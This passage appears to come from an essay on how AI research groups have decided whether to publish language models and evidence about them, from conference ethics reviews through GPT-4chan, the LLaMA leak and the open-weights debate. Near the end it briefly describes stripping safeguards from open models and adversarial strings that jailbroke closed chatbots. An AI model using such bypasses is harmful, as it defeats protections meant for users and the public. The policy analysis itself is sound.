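Other conferences copied parts of the system. By 2022 the main conferences on language research, including ACL and its North American counterpart NAACL, were conducting ethics reviews and asking authors to discuss the impact of their work. The NAACL organisers listed good practice on paying crowdworkers, collecting data from websites, describing people's identities and reporting the environmental cost of training. They put potential harm to society in a final category called "other". Shevlane sees this as further evidence that reviewers drift towards problems they can observe. ACL's current checklist has a question on a paper's potential risks and several on the licences and intended uses of its artifacts.

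ICML made an impact statement compulsory in 2024, but its template supplied a stock sentence for papers with no unusual risks. The sentence mentions many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hecht and colleagues had expected authors to write such boilerplate themselves.

USENIX Security, a leading conference on computer security, requires more of authors on both harm and sharing. Since 2025 it has expected them to share their artifacts openly by default and to explain in the paper why they are withholding any. They must also discuss the ethics of their work. Unlike security researchers, researchers who build a risky language model usually have no manufacturer to warn and no patch to wait for. AI conferences could still require authors to justify what they withhold, so that readers would know whether the reason was danger, privacy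 or business.

### Nature and AlphaFold 3

Journals often have firmer rules on sharing than conferences do. Pineau and colleagues note that the *Nature* journals normally expect authors to give readers access to their code and data. In May 2024 *Nature* made an exception for AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company, the drug developer Isomorphic Labs. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs, and is not a language model. The companies published a detailed description of the method but neither the code nor the weights. Scientists could use the model for non-commercial work through a free website, with a daily limit and a restricted choice of molecules.

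More than 1,000 people signed an open letter arguing that other scientists could not test or build on the results, and that *Nature* had failed to apply its own policy. The journal's editors replied in an editorial that private companies fund most of the world's research and development, much of which never appears in a peer-reviewed journal. They wanted companies to keep submitting their work.

DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts before the launch, but its restrictions seem to have had more to do with business. Pushmeet Kohli, one of its research leaders, told *Nature*'s reporters that the company had to balance access for scientists with Isomorphic's ability to develop drugs commercially. Within days of the paper's publication, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so in November 2024. Anyone could then download the code for non-commercial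 use, but academics had to apply for the weights. Other groups had already begun publishing models based on the paper's description.

The protest probably sped up the release, since DeepMind made its promise only after scientists complained. *Nature* had more power before publication, when it could have refused to accept the paper without the code. A university group asking for the same exception could not have argued that the journal needed to attract private research.

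### A proposal to check companies' safety claims

Companies also publish safety claims that outsiders cannot check, many of them in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, tests and risks. A company may report that its model gives too little help with biological weapons to cause concern, but keep the test questions secret because they are dangerous. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, point out that researchers usually provide more evidence for an ordinary test score than companies do for such safety claims, although governments and customers may rely on the claims.

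The four Oxford researchers want NeurIPS to require authors to list each safety claim about a highly capable model and the evidence for it. The rule would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly 30 times the estimate for GPT-3. It would also apply to any paper that tests a model for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons, hacking without human help or copying itself. A bare test score would be exempt unless authors used it to argue that a model was safe enough to release.

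They would then assign each claim to one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publishing the evidence adds no material risk | Test questions, code, scoring rules and model version | A normal scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication is risky but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | A strong conclusion, with stated limits |
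| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why nobody else can see the evidence | Background only, not a conclusion that the model is safe to release |

(Biosecurity researchers have proposed tiers of access for biological data as well.)

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the controlled tier with an invented case in which researchers claim that their model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 questions about weapons. The panel receives the questions, the scoring instructions and access to the model. It finds that the program marking the answers disagrees with human markers about 8% of the time, and that the researchers tested the model only by asking it questions, not by letting it act on its own. The panel publishes these limits but not the questions, so that readers learn how far to trust the claim without would-be attackers learning much.

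NeurIPS would introduce the system over three years. In the first year, authors would only answer extra checklist questions and list their claims. In the second, a panel of five to seven people with no ties to the companies would examine at most five papers per round. Government AI safety institutes and independent testers would keep the secret material on their own secure systems. In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing how much outsiders had checked, and NeurIPS could reject papers whose authors had misused the controlled tier.

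Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections to their proposal. One is that some evidence is too dangerous to publish, which is why they propose the two lower tiers. Another is that a laboratory test may not predict how a model behaves in public use, so authors would have to describe exactly what they tested and under what conditions. They also consider the objection that panel members might leak secrets or favour a company. To reduce this risk, members would serve fixed terms, withdraw from cases involving recent collaborators and work on systems that log their access.

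The other two objections are that companies do not need NeurIPS, and that stricter rules would drive them away. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still submit important work because peer review gives it credibility that their own reports lack. They add that readers should know if a company cannot show its evidence even to a confidential panel.

This reply is less convincing than the others. The proposal's main example of unverifiable claims is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 in its own technical and risk reports, and a NeurIPS rule would not have applied to those. *Nature*'s handling of AlphaFold 3 also showed that a publisher may relax its rules to keep a company's work. The proposal would do more for papers that companies and universities already send to the conference, and its first-year step would cost little because it needs no panel or secure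 systems. Readers of those papers could at least see which safety claims nobody outside the company had been able to check.

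## Open releases and public condemnations in 2022

In May 2022, two years after OpenAI described GPT-3, Meta gave outside researchers their first chance to obtain the weights of a language model of that size, OPT-175B. In July, a volunteer project called BigScience posted its own model, BLOOM, for anyone to download. Both groups wanted to open up research on large models, but Meta tried to prevent misuse by checking who its users were, while BigScience wrote a licence that prohibited certain uses.

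### OPT-175B, for researchers who ask

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) described a family of models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, whose design and settings closely followed GPT-3's. On 16 standard language tasks given without examples, the largest model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten, did worse on three, and gave erratic results on the other three.

Anyone could download the versions of Meta's model with up to 66 billion weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and company laboratories could apply to use the largest version, and those Meta accepted could not use it commercially. Meta excluded military researchers and people who worked with biometric or surveillance data, according to *GPT-Free*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

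Zhang and colleagues argued that researchers needed the weights to find out why such models produce biased or abusive text. They also wanted to spare others from having to train another copy, estimating that training OPT-175B had emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 500 tons for GPT-3. Both arguments would support giving the model to everyone, but Meta restricted access, saying OPT-175B was not ready for public use. It produced abusive text more often than GPT-3 did and showed stronger stereotypes in most of the categories tested, probably because its training data included many conversations from Reddit. The team did not try to correct this because its main aim was to replicate GPT-3. It called the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

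By late July Meta had received more than 4,500 requests and admitted 668 organisations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities, as Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reported. It gave priority to applicants who had published before, wrote from an institution's email address and explained their plans in detail. Staff checked each form by hand before sending a link to the weights. Rowan Zellers had used a similar process for Grover in 2019, with about 30 teams. Meta's criteria would probably have given low priority to students like those who copied GPT-2.

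Meta also published its logbook, a daily record of the training. The team used 992 graphics processors. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service. The training job was running only 52% to 59% of the time, according to *OPT 175B*, a set of notes on the project. Papers on large models usually leave out such problems. Sameer Singh, who studies language models at the University of California, Irvine, thought this information might be more useful to researchers than the model itself, according to the university's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*.

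If Singh was right, the logbook was also useful to anyone who wanted to build a large model without Meta's approval. Meta presented it only as a gain in transparency, and said in its announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), that the notes would help other researchers build on the work. Connor Leahy had considered OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 more dangerous than the model's weights because other laboratories could learn from the paper what to build.

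### BLOOM, for anyone who accepts the rules

French public bodies gave BigScience time on Jean Zay, a state-funded supercomputer. This provided the computing power that universities had lacked to copy GPT-3. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, started the project with language researchers in France, and more than 1,200 people registered to take part. Contributors included Aaron Gokaslan, who had copied GPT-2 as a student, and Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's final report on GPT-2.

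Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) complained in *BLOOM* that high costs had shut most of the research community out of developing large models. One result was that most models learned mainly from English text. Their model, BLOOM, had 176 billion weights and learned from text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

BigScience released the code under an ordinary open-source licence but wrote a new one for the weights, a Responsible AI License (RAIL). It lets people use the model for free, including in products, except for 13 listed uses. For example, users may not use BLOOM to break the law, exploit children or give medical advice, and they may not publish its text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. The rules also apply to altered versions of BLOOM and to other models trained on its output. BigScience wrote in the licence that it wanted to take "tangible steps" against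 inappropriate uses and did not aim to impose its values on users.

| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | BigScience, a volunteer collaboration |
| Who could get the weights | Researchers whom Meta approved | Anyone who accepted the licence |
| Commercial use | Forbidden | Allowed, except for the 13 forbidden uses |
| Main languages | English | 46 languages |
| Records of the work | Logbook and code | Training reports, code and a description of the model's limits |

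### Can anyone enforce such a licence?

BigScience soon adapted the licence for use with other models, with almost no changes of substance, according to Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. A critique of the adapted version, *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), describes a hypothetical case in which BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a stranger online. It is unclear whether the victim, who was never a party to the licence, could sue for breach of it. BigScience might have no direct agreement with the harasser either, and it is unclear whether it could sue the second company for doing nothing.

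The critique compares this with a lawsuit over ordinary software. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, bought Vizio televisions and argued that, as a buyer, it could enforce a licence requiring Vizio to share source code. If courts accept such arguments, victims of a misused model might have a similar claim.

However, someone has to notice a breach before anyone can sue, and BigScience can't see what people do with their copies. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces a description of BLOOM's output as "hardly distinguishable from text written by humans", so people will often fail to recognise unlabelled text as machine-written. Some users also disputed the rules. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that project member yjernite opened, one user raised "a serious concern" about the clause on machine-written text.

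The licence probably has the most effect on companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, and little effect on anonymous fraudsters. Meta could not watch its users either, but it knew who had received the weights and could question them if an unauthorised copy appeared. OpenAI could cut off a user through its API, but neither group could do so.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher made YouTube videos about AI research and was chief technology officer of the company DeepJudge. A month before BLOOM appeared, he fine-tuned GPT-J, EleutherAI's open model, on more than three years of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for racist and misogynist abuse. BLOOM's licence would have forbidden doing this with BLOOM. Other researchers had already published the posts as a dataset.

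The result, GPT-4chan, imitated the board's users well. Kilcher connected it to a program that automatically posted more than 30,000 messages on /pol/ without disclosing that they came from a bot. He also put the weights on Hugging Face's website. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) points out that anyone with a little technical knowledge could then download the model and generate similar posts.

People had downloaded Kilcher's model more than 1,000 times before Hugging Face restricted it, Fortune (2022) reported. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, responded himself on the model's discussion page. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said that Hugging Face would probably have tried to discourage it if Kilcher had asked. On 7 June he announced that staff had "rushed a first version of the gating", which restricted downloads. The company later disabled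 access altogether but could do nothing about the copies people already had.

Kilcher described the project as "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He asked one critic twice for "an actual, concrete instance of 'harm'" and complained that he was "being elegantly ignored", according to Fortune. His defence is strongest as an argument about marginal risk, because people on /pol/ were already writing hateful posts in huge numbers and it is hard to show that 30,000 more made anything worse. But Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent, and a university researcher would normally need an ethics board's approval before doing that. The forum /pol/ was also a risky place for a prank because its critics had linked it to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo the month before.

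Two Stanford professors, the computer scientist Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich, organised a public statement against Kilcher. It had 360 signatures by 5 July. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* quotes the statement's claims that he "undermines the responsible practice of AI science" and that "his actions deserve censure".

"Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan" objected to Kilcher running the bot on 4chan and disguising what it was. The signers accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as learning to detect it. They mentioned his release of the model only when describing how he had excused himself. They did not ask for the model to be removed, so Hugging Face went further than they did.

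Because this aim was narrow, people who disagreed about releasing models could all sign. Mona Diab had just helped publish OPT, and Colin Raffel and Alexander Rush were major contributors to BLOOM. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Aidan Gomez ran Cohere, which sold access to its models through an API. Joelle Pineau, who had led NeurIPS's work on reproducibility and was now a director of Meta's AI laboratory, also signed. She later argued that outside scrutiny makes developers hold themselves to a higher standard, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. The signers could agree that nobody should run a covert, abusive bot, but that did not settle who should have been able to download GPT-J or GPT-4chan.

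The hatefulness of the text probably mattered to them as much as the deception. Liam Porr had also hidden the source of the self-help articles he published using GPT-3 in 2020, and OpenAI had not intervened.

Some observers thought the response excessive. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticized the "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" of a letter against a single independent researcher. The signers included employees of some of the world's richest companies, but they had few other ways to respond, because a conference cannot reject an experiment that its author publishes on YouTube.

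### Galactica

In November 2022 Meta faced public criticism for its own model, Galactica, which had up to 120 billion weights and was trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. Its researchers put a demonstration online that let anyone ask the model to summarise research or write an encyclopedia-style article. Scientists quickly posted examples of confident nonsense, including references to papers that did not exist. They feared that such text would mislead readers and end up in the scientific literature.

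Meta took the demonstration down after three days but left the weights available for download under a non-commercial licence. Researchers could still study the model, as could anyone else willing to ignore the licence.

Meta had withdrawn the Galactica service, where it could monitor and filter use, but kept offering the weights, which gave it no such control. OpenAI had made the opposite choice with GPT-3. Meta's choice makes sense if the main danger was that casual visitors would believe what they read, since someone who installs a large model is more likely to know its faults, but it does little to stop people who want convincing false papers. The complaint had also changed since OpenAI warned that GPT-2 wrote too well. Galactica's critics objected that Meta had advertised an unreliable model as a tool for science.

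### Three proposals for common rules

By then three groups had tried to write rules that others could share. The first was the Partnership on AI, which had advised Salesforce on releasing CTRL. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. It asked individual researchers to report more about their work, including its possible consequences, and to discuss those consequences openly with colleagues. It asked heads of research to review risks early and to praise people who pointed them out. It asked conferences to consider how well authors had discussed the consequences of their work, and to set up a separate panel for papers that seemed dangerous. The panel might suggest cutting some details, releasing a model in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

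Some of this advice supports both openness and caution. For example, reporting how much compute was used helps other researchers repeat the work and shows how much a malicious group would have to spend. The Partnership wanted authors to write more about consequences when their advance was larger, but recognised that this might lead them to play down their results. It also warned that discussing misuse could give attackers a guide.

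The Partnership saw that universities and companies followed different customs. Critics accused companies of withholding code and data. The companies sometimes had good safety reasons, but outsiders could not easily distinguish these from a wish to protect valuable technology. The Partnership suggested that authors disclose any changes their employers had made to a paper, and left the wider problem for further discussion.

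A year later, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a permanent review board. It appeared two weeks after Meta announced OPT-175B. At the time, EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience favoured broadly open release. OpenAI offered an API to the public, and Microsoft offered one to selected academics. Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models.

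Under the proposal, a company would announce which models it was willing to share and what research it thought most urgent. A researcher would reply with a two- or three-page plan stating what kind of access the work needed and how to manage the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the company, would review the plan and make a recommendation. The company would then decide, and others would be able to see if it went against the board. Liang and colleagues expected general norms to emerge from many such decisions about particular researchers and models, much as judges build up law from cases.

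The board would have helped academics who wanted more access than an API allowed. It would have offered little to groups that already released their weights publicly, and it would have had no power over companies that preferred to share nothing. It also could not have stopped Kilcher, because it would have dealt only with research access and anyone could download GPT-J without permission.

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21, which all sold access to language models, published joint principles on 2 June 2022, the day before Kilcher released GPT-4chan. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), which sets out the principles, tells providers to forbid harmful uses and enforce the ban, test for and document a model's weaknesses, and share what they learn about safety and misuse. It also calls for decent working conditions for the people who review a model's output.

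The companies hoped that the principles would be useful regardless of how a group released its model. But the enforcement measures they listed included limiting how fast customers can generate text, filtering that text and watching for unusual activity. These measures work only if the model stays on its owner's servers, so BigScience could not apply them to downloaded copies of BLOOM. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft published statements of support alongside the principles, and Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience did not. Liang welcomed the principles as a first step but said that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result.

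### Why no common body resulted

Each group adopted the advice that suited its existing aims. Meta cited the Partnership's recommendations as a reason for publishing its logbook and code, and thanked Liang and his colleague Rishi Bommasani for discussing the release. NeurIPS was already running a separate ethics review. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 based their principles on their own experience running APIs. BigScience wrote its own ethical charter and licence. The Stanford board remained a proposal.

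No one had the authority to make these groups accept a decision they disliked, and none of the proposals included it. Liang and colleagues would have let the developer make the final decision. They also wanted developers on the board, because a board without them might get less done. The groups were also trying to solve different problems. The Partnership was mainly concerned with papers, Stanford with researchers' access, and the three companies with paying customers. A single body would first have had to decide whether publishing weights was acceptable at all, the question that divided the groups most.

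There had also been no event that forced an agreement. The Partnership had considered an advisory body like the American biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers. It noted that the US government had created that board after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters of 2001, and hoped that AI researchers would not wait for a similar shock. GPT-4chan and Galactica embarrassed people, but nobody could show that either had done serious damage, and most researchers could condemn Kilcher without changing their own habits.

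Two years later, people were still arguing about whether to publish weights. Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the debate of the previous eighteen months "especially vigorous". Partnership on AI (2024) now gave separate advice on the most capable models, recommending that developers test them internally and through limited external releases. It still told developers to work with academics and governments, but it pointed them to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, for new ways of assessing risk.

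## GPT-4's missing details and the LLaMA leak, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights in 2020, but it explained in detail how it had built the model. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld most of the explanation too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mainly covers what the model can do and what harm it might cause. On a simulated bar exam, for example, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. The report omits GPT-4's size, the text it was trained on and the amount of compute used to train it.

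The paper on GPT-3 by Brown and colleagues had answered all these questions. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

| | GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion weights in 96 layers | Not stated |
| Training data | Five datasets, with the size and share of each | Public data "such as internet data", and licensed data |
| Amount of text | 300 billion tokens | Not stated |
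| Training method | Text prediction, with the main settings for eight sizes of model | Text prediction, then training on people's ratings of answers; no settings |
| Hardware | V100 graphics processors in a Microsoft cluster | Not stated |
| Compute | A chart of the total for each size | Only relative to smaller test models |
| Test questions in the training data | Admitted that a bug had left some in | Admitted that some exam questions and part of a benchmark were in it |
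| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

Published figures for training compute had let outsiders compare models from rival companies. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists about eight times as much training compute for Google's largest model, PaLM, as for GPT-3. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left this figure out, so readers could not use the report to make the same comparison.

OpenAI did publish one finding about compute. It had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction used the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI's graph shows that the prediction was accurate, but it gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot tell how much any of the models used.

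### Competition, safety and a report nobody could check

OpenAI said it left out the details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that both reasons were "self evident", according to a copy of the interview on downes.ca. Fortune (2023) reported that he also rejected OpenAI's earlier openness, saying "Flat out, we were wrong" because AGI would at some point be "unbelievably potent".

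That safety argument was about a future system, whereas OpenAI already had competitors. The missing details would also have been most useful to organisations rich enough to train a similar model, which were mostly those competitors, and of little use to a fraudster. Withholding them may still have made the world safer by slowing a race between laboratories, which some of OpenAI's staff had feared the GPT-3 paper would start. But slowing rivals also protects OpenAI's sales, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which reason mattered more. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy* suggested a third motive, avoiding the copyright disputes that makers of image generators faced over their training data.

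Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at Nomic AI, complained on Twitter that the 98-page GPT-4 paper disclosed "*nothing*" about the training data. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) could only speculate that GPT-4 combined several specialised networks.

The secrecy also made GPT-4's test results harder to check. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model's scores can be inflated if the test questions were in its training data, and that outsiders need to know something about the data to find out. OpenAI looked for such overlaps itself, ran each exam again without the questions GPT-4 had already seen, and reported the lower of the two scores. This procedure was careful, but readers had to trust OpenAI's account of which questions those were. Outsiders could still test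 GPT-4 on new questions, and OpenAI published software for running such tests. It also planned to share more technical details with outside parties who would advise it on weighing secrecy against scientific value, but it did not promise to publish them.

### LLaMA escapes in a week

Meta had taken nearly the opposite approach in February. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four models with 7 to 65 billion weights and explained how to build them. The models were trained only on publicly available text, two-thirds of it from Common Crawl, and the paper listed the share of every source. Training the largest model took 2,048 graphics processors about 21 days. That is about a million processor-hours, or $1.9 million at the cloud price of $1.80 an hour that Kapoor and colleagues used for a later Meta model.

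The team trained small models on far more text than usual, up to 1.4 trillion tokens. This made training less efficient but produced models that took less computing power to run. The 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most tests, although it was less than a tenth of the size and ran on a single graphics processor.

Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers it approved case by case, much as it had with OPT-175B. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the model on 4chan, according to Future Timeline's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Copies spread quickly, and someone asked Meta to add the link to its own code page, as CyberScoop reported. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Meta said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune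 (2023).

### Alpaca, an imitation for under $600

In *Alpaca*, published on 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford showed how much a small group could do with LLaMA. The team wanted a model that followed instructions as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did, because academics had no comparable model they could examine. They started with 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3.5 produce more in the same style, with answers, which gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

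Five of the students on the team then compared answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and GPT-3.5's 89 times. The test was small, the judges had worked on Alpaca, and Alpaca made up facts more often than GPT-3.5. The low price also didn't include what Meta had spent on LLaMA. Still, $500 worth of GPT-3.5's text was enough to train a fair imitation of it, despite OpenAI's limits on how much text its customers could generate.

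The team published its data and training recipe and opened an online demonstration. It held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the recipe would show bad actors what was possible, but thought the benefits to research were greater. They argued that releasing the data, code and weights as well would add little risk because the recipe was so simple.

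The Stanford researchers were more cautious about the demonstration, filtering harmful text and adding a hidden statistical mark so that others could recognise the output. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that they took it down on 21 March because of "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". The team added that it had mostly served its purpose, which was to present the research, and the code stayed online. Meta had made a similar choice with Galactica, but here cost was part of the reason, since a running service needs processors and staff while a posted file needs almost nothing.

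### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a Senate technology subcommittee, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread and had apparently not assessed the risk in any meaningful way. They compared Meta's sparse account of possible misuse with OpenAI's much longer one for GPT-4. Meta had published much more than OpenAI about how its model was built, but much less about its dangers.

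The senators gave the example of a note from a supposed son begging for money, which LLaMA wrote when asked but ChatGPT refused to write. They had little evidence of actual harm from LLaMA. They mentioned people using it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca's wrong and troubling answers. They also accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating AI, and that people had misused closed models too. They asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered an API instead.

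VentureBeat reported that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach". In July Meta released Llama 2, this time without restricting the weights to researchers. Businesses could use the model unless they had more than 700 million monthly users. The licence also forbade using the model's output to train other language models, as the Stanford team had done with GPT-3.5's output.

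Meta had business reasons to change its policy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that a company can build outsiders' improvements to an open model into its own products and also improve its reputation. The 700-million-user limit kept the largest rival platforms from using the model without Meta's permission. Meta also had less to lose by opening the next model after the leak, because a version of its technology was already circulating without earning Meta any credit.

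### What the leak showed about researcher-only access

Sending weights to many researchers is risky even if nearly all are trustworthy. If each of the 668 organisations that Meta had admitted for OPT-175B had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 49%. LLaMA was also much more tempting to copy than OPT-175B, because ordinary people could run the smaller versions. Seger and colleagues expected frequent leaks, since the weights of most models fit in a file smaller than 256 gigabytes that people can pass on without leaving a trace.

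After LLaMA leaked on 4chan, Meta's restrictions mainly affected people who obeyed them. DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers kept to the licence, as the Stanford team did when it held back Alpaca's weights.

The leak does not discredit vetted access in general. Meta vetted its users but then gave them the weights. If it had let approved researchers use LLaMA only on Meta's own computers, they would have had no copy to post. They would also have had less freedom, as with GPT-3, unless Meta had built a service that let them inspect and alter the weights remotely. Giving weights to people who promise not to share them is much cheaper, but it can only delay the spread of a model that many people want, in this case by about a week.

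### The case for keeping some models closed

Seger and colleagues thought open release had so far done much more good than harm and that existing models probably lacked the most dangerous abilities. They did not argue that Llama 2 was too dangerous to publish, but they worried that models might soon help non-experts make biological weapons or attack power grids and other vital systems. Anthropic had reported in 2023 that its model probably contributed little to the misuse of biology, but that the contribution could become significant in two to three years.

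Once such a model is public, its developer cannot take it back. Users can remove its safeguards. Deleting a single line of code turned off the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning a language model takes more skill, but can restore abilities that the developer tried to remove. If the developer later fixes a flaw, attackers have no reason to install the new version. An open model can also endanger closed ones. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

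Like Shevlane and Dafoe, Seger and colleagues doubted that openness would help defenders more than attackers, as it usually does with ordinary software, because finding a flaw in a large model is slow and expensive, and repairing it is often difficult. They wanted developers to pursue the benefits of openness by other means, such as staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and a public say in how companies run their models. Since companies might not do this voluntarily, Seger and colleagues also wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough.

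Their argument relies on a forecast, but it is a reasonable one to act on. A company can still publish a wrongly withheld model a year later, but it can't recall a model once it is published. The proposed alternatives are weaker because most of them let the developer decide who may study its model, and OpenAI's record with GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave academics reason to doubt that they would get what they needed.

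### The case for open weights

Kapoor and colleagues were 25 researchers, some from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all published model weights. They agreed that release is irreversible and that developers cannot monitor downloaded copies. But they objected to letting a few companies decide what is acceptable for a technology that people increasingly use to get information and communicate. With the weights, others can set different rules. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can keep the exact version they tested, whereas companies regularly retire old models, which makes experiments on them impossible to repeat. Researchers can also study abusive text that a company's filters would suppress.

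These benefits have limits. Publishing a model's weights does not disclose its training data, which researchers need to trace the source of its biases. Open models may increase competition among companies that build products with AI, but they do little to reduce concentration in the market for AI chips.

Kapoor and colleagues wanted critics to measure the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do with search engines, older software or closed models. They proposed a six-step test and applied it to the fear that hackers would use open models to find software flaws automatically.

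| Step | The case of finding software flaws |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what? | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws they can exploit |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automatic tools, and need only one flaw while defenders must guard against all of them |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders use the same tools to find and patch flaws, protect systems in several layers, and pay outsiders who report problems |
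| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model; owners of closed models would also struggle to tell attackers from honest testers |
| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Language models help defenders search more of their code, and defenders know their own systems better |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models do not greatly change the balance |

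Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. Using the same test, they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce, there were known victims, and the models could run on a phone. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increased risk.

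The two groups disagree more about what to do when evidence is missing than about the facts. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence before anyone restricts a model, while Seger and colleagues want a thorough risk assessment before anyone releases one. The marginal risk test helps expose vague fears, such as the worry that a model will reveal biology already on Wikipedia. It is less suited to deciding whether to release a model, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. Each open model also changes the baseline, a weakness the test shares with OpenAI's step-by-step reasoning about GPT-2.

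### The US government decides to watch

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report adopted the marginal risk approach, counting a risk from open models only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology, and from models already released. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model did not justify publishing another.

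It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, if necessary by limiting access to some models. The evidence would include how long open models took to catch up with the best closed ones, since the closed models could show in advance what open models might later be able to do.

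NTIA acknowledged two difficulties with its plan. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they might find proof of a danger only after a release that nobody could reverse. The government also did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. Another weakness was the report's scope, which excluded models with fewer than 10 billion weights, including the smallest LLaMA, on which the Stanford team built Alpaca.

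### What later evidence has done to the argument

The warning time has since become short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best open-weight models about a year behind closed ones in general ability. The gap was smaller in hacking. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Part of this evidence came from only a handful of simulated networks. The gap between release dates also doesn't measure how much time an attacker loses by waiting for an open model, or how much time defenders need to put a fix in place.

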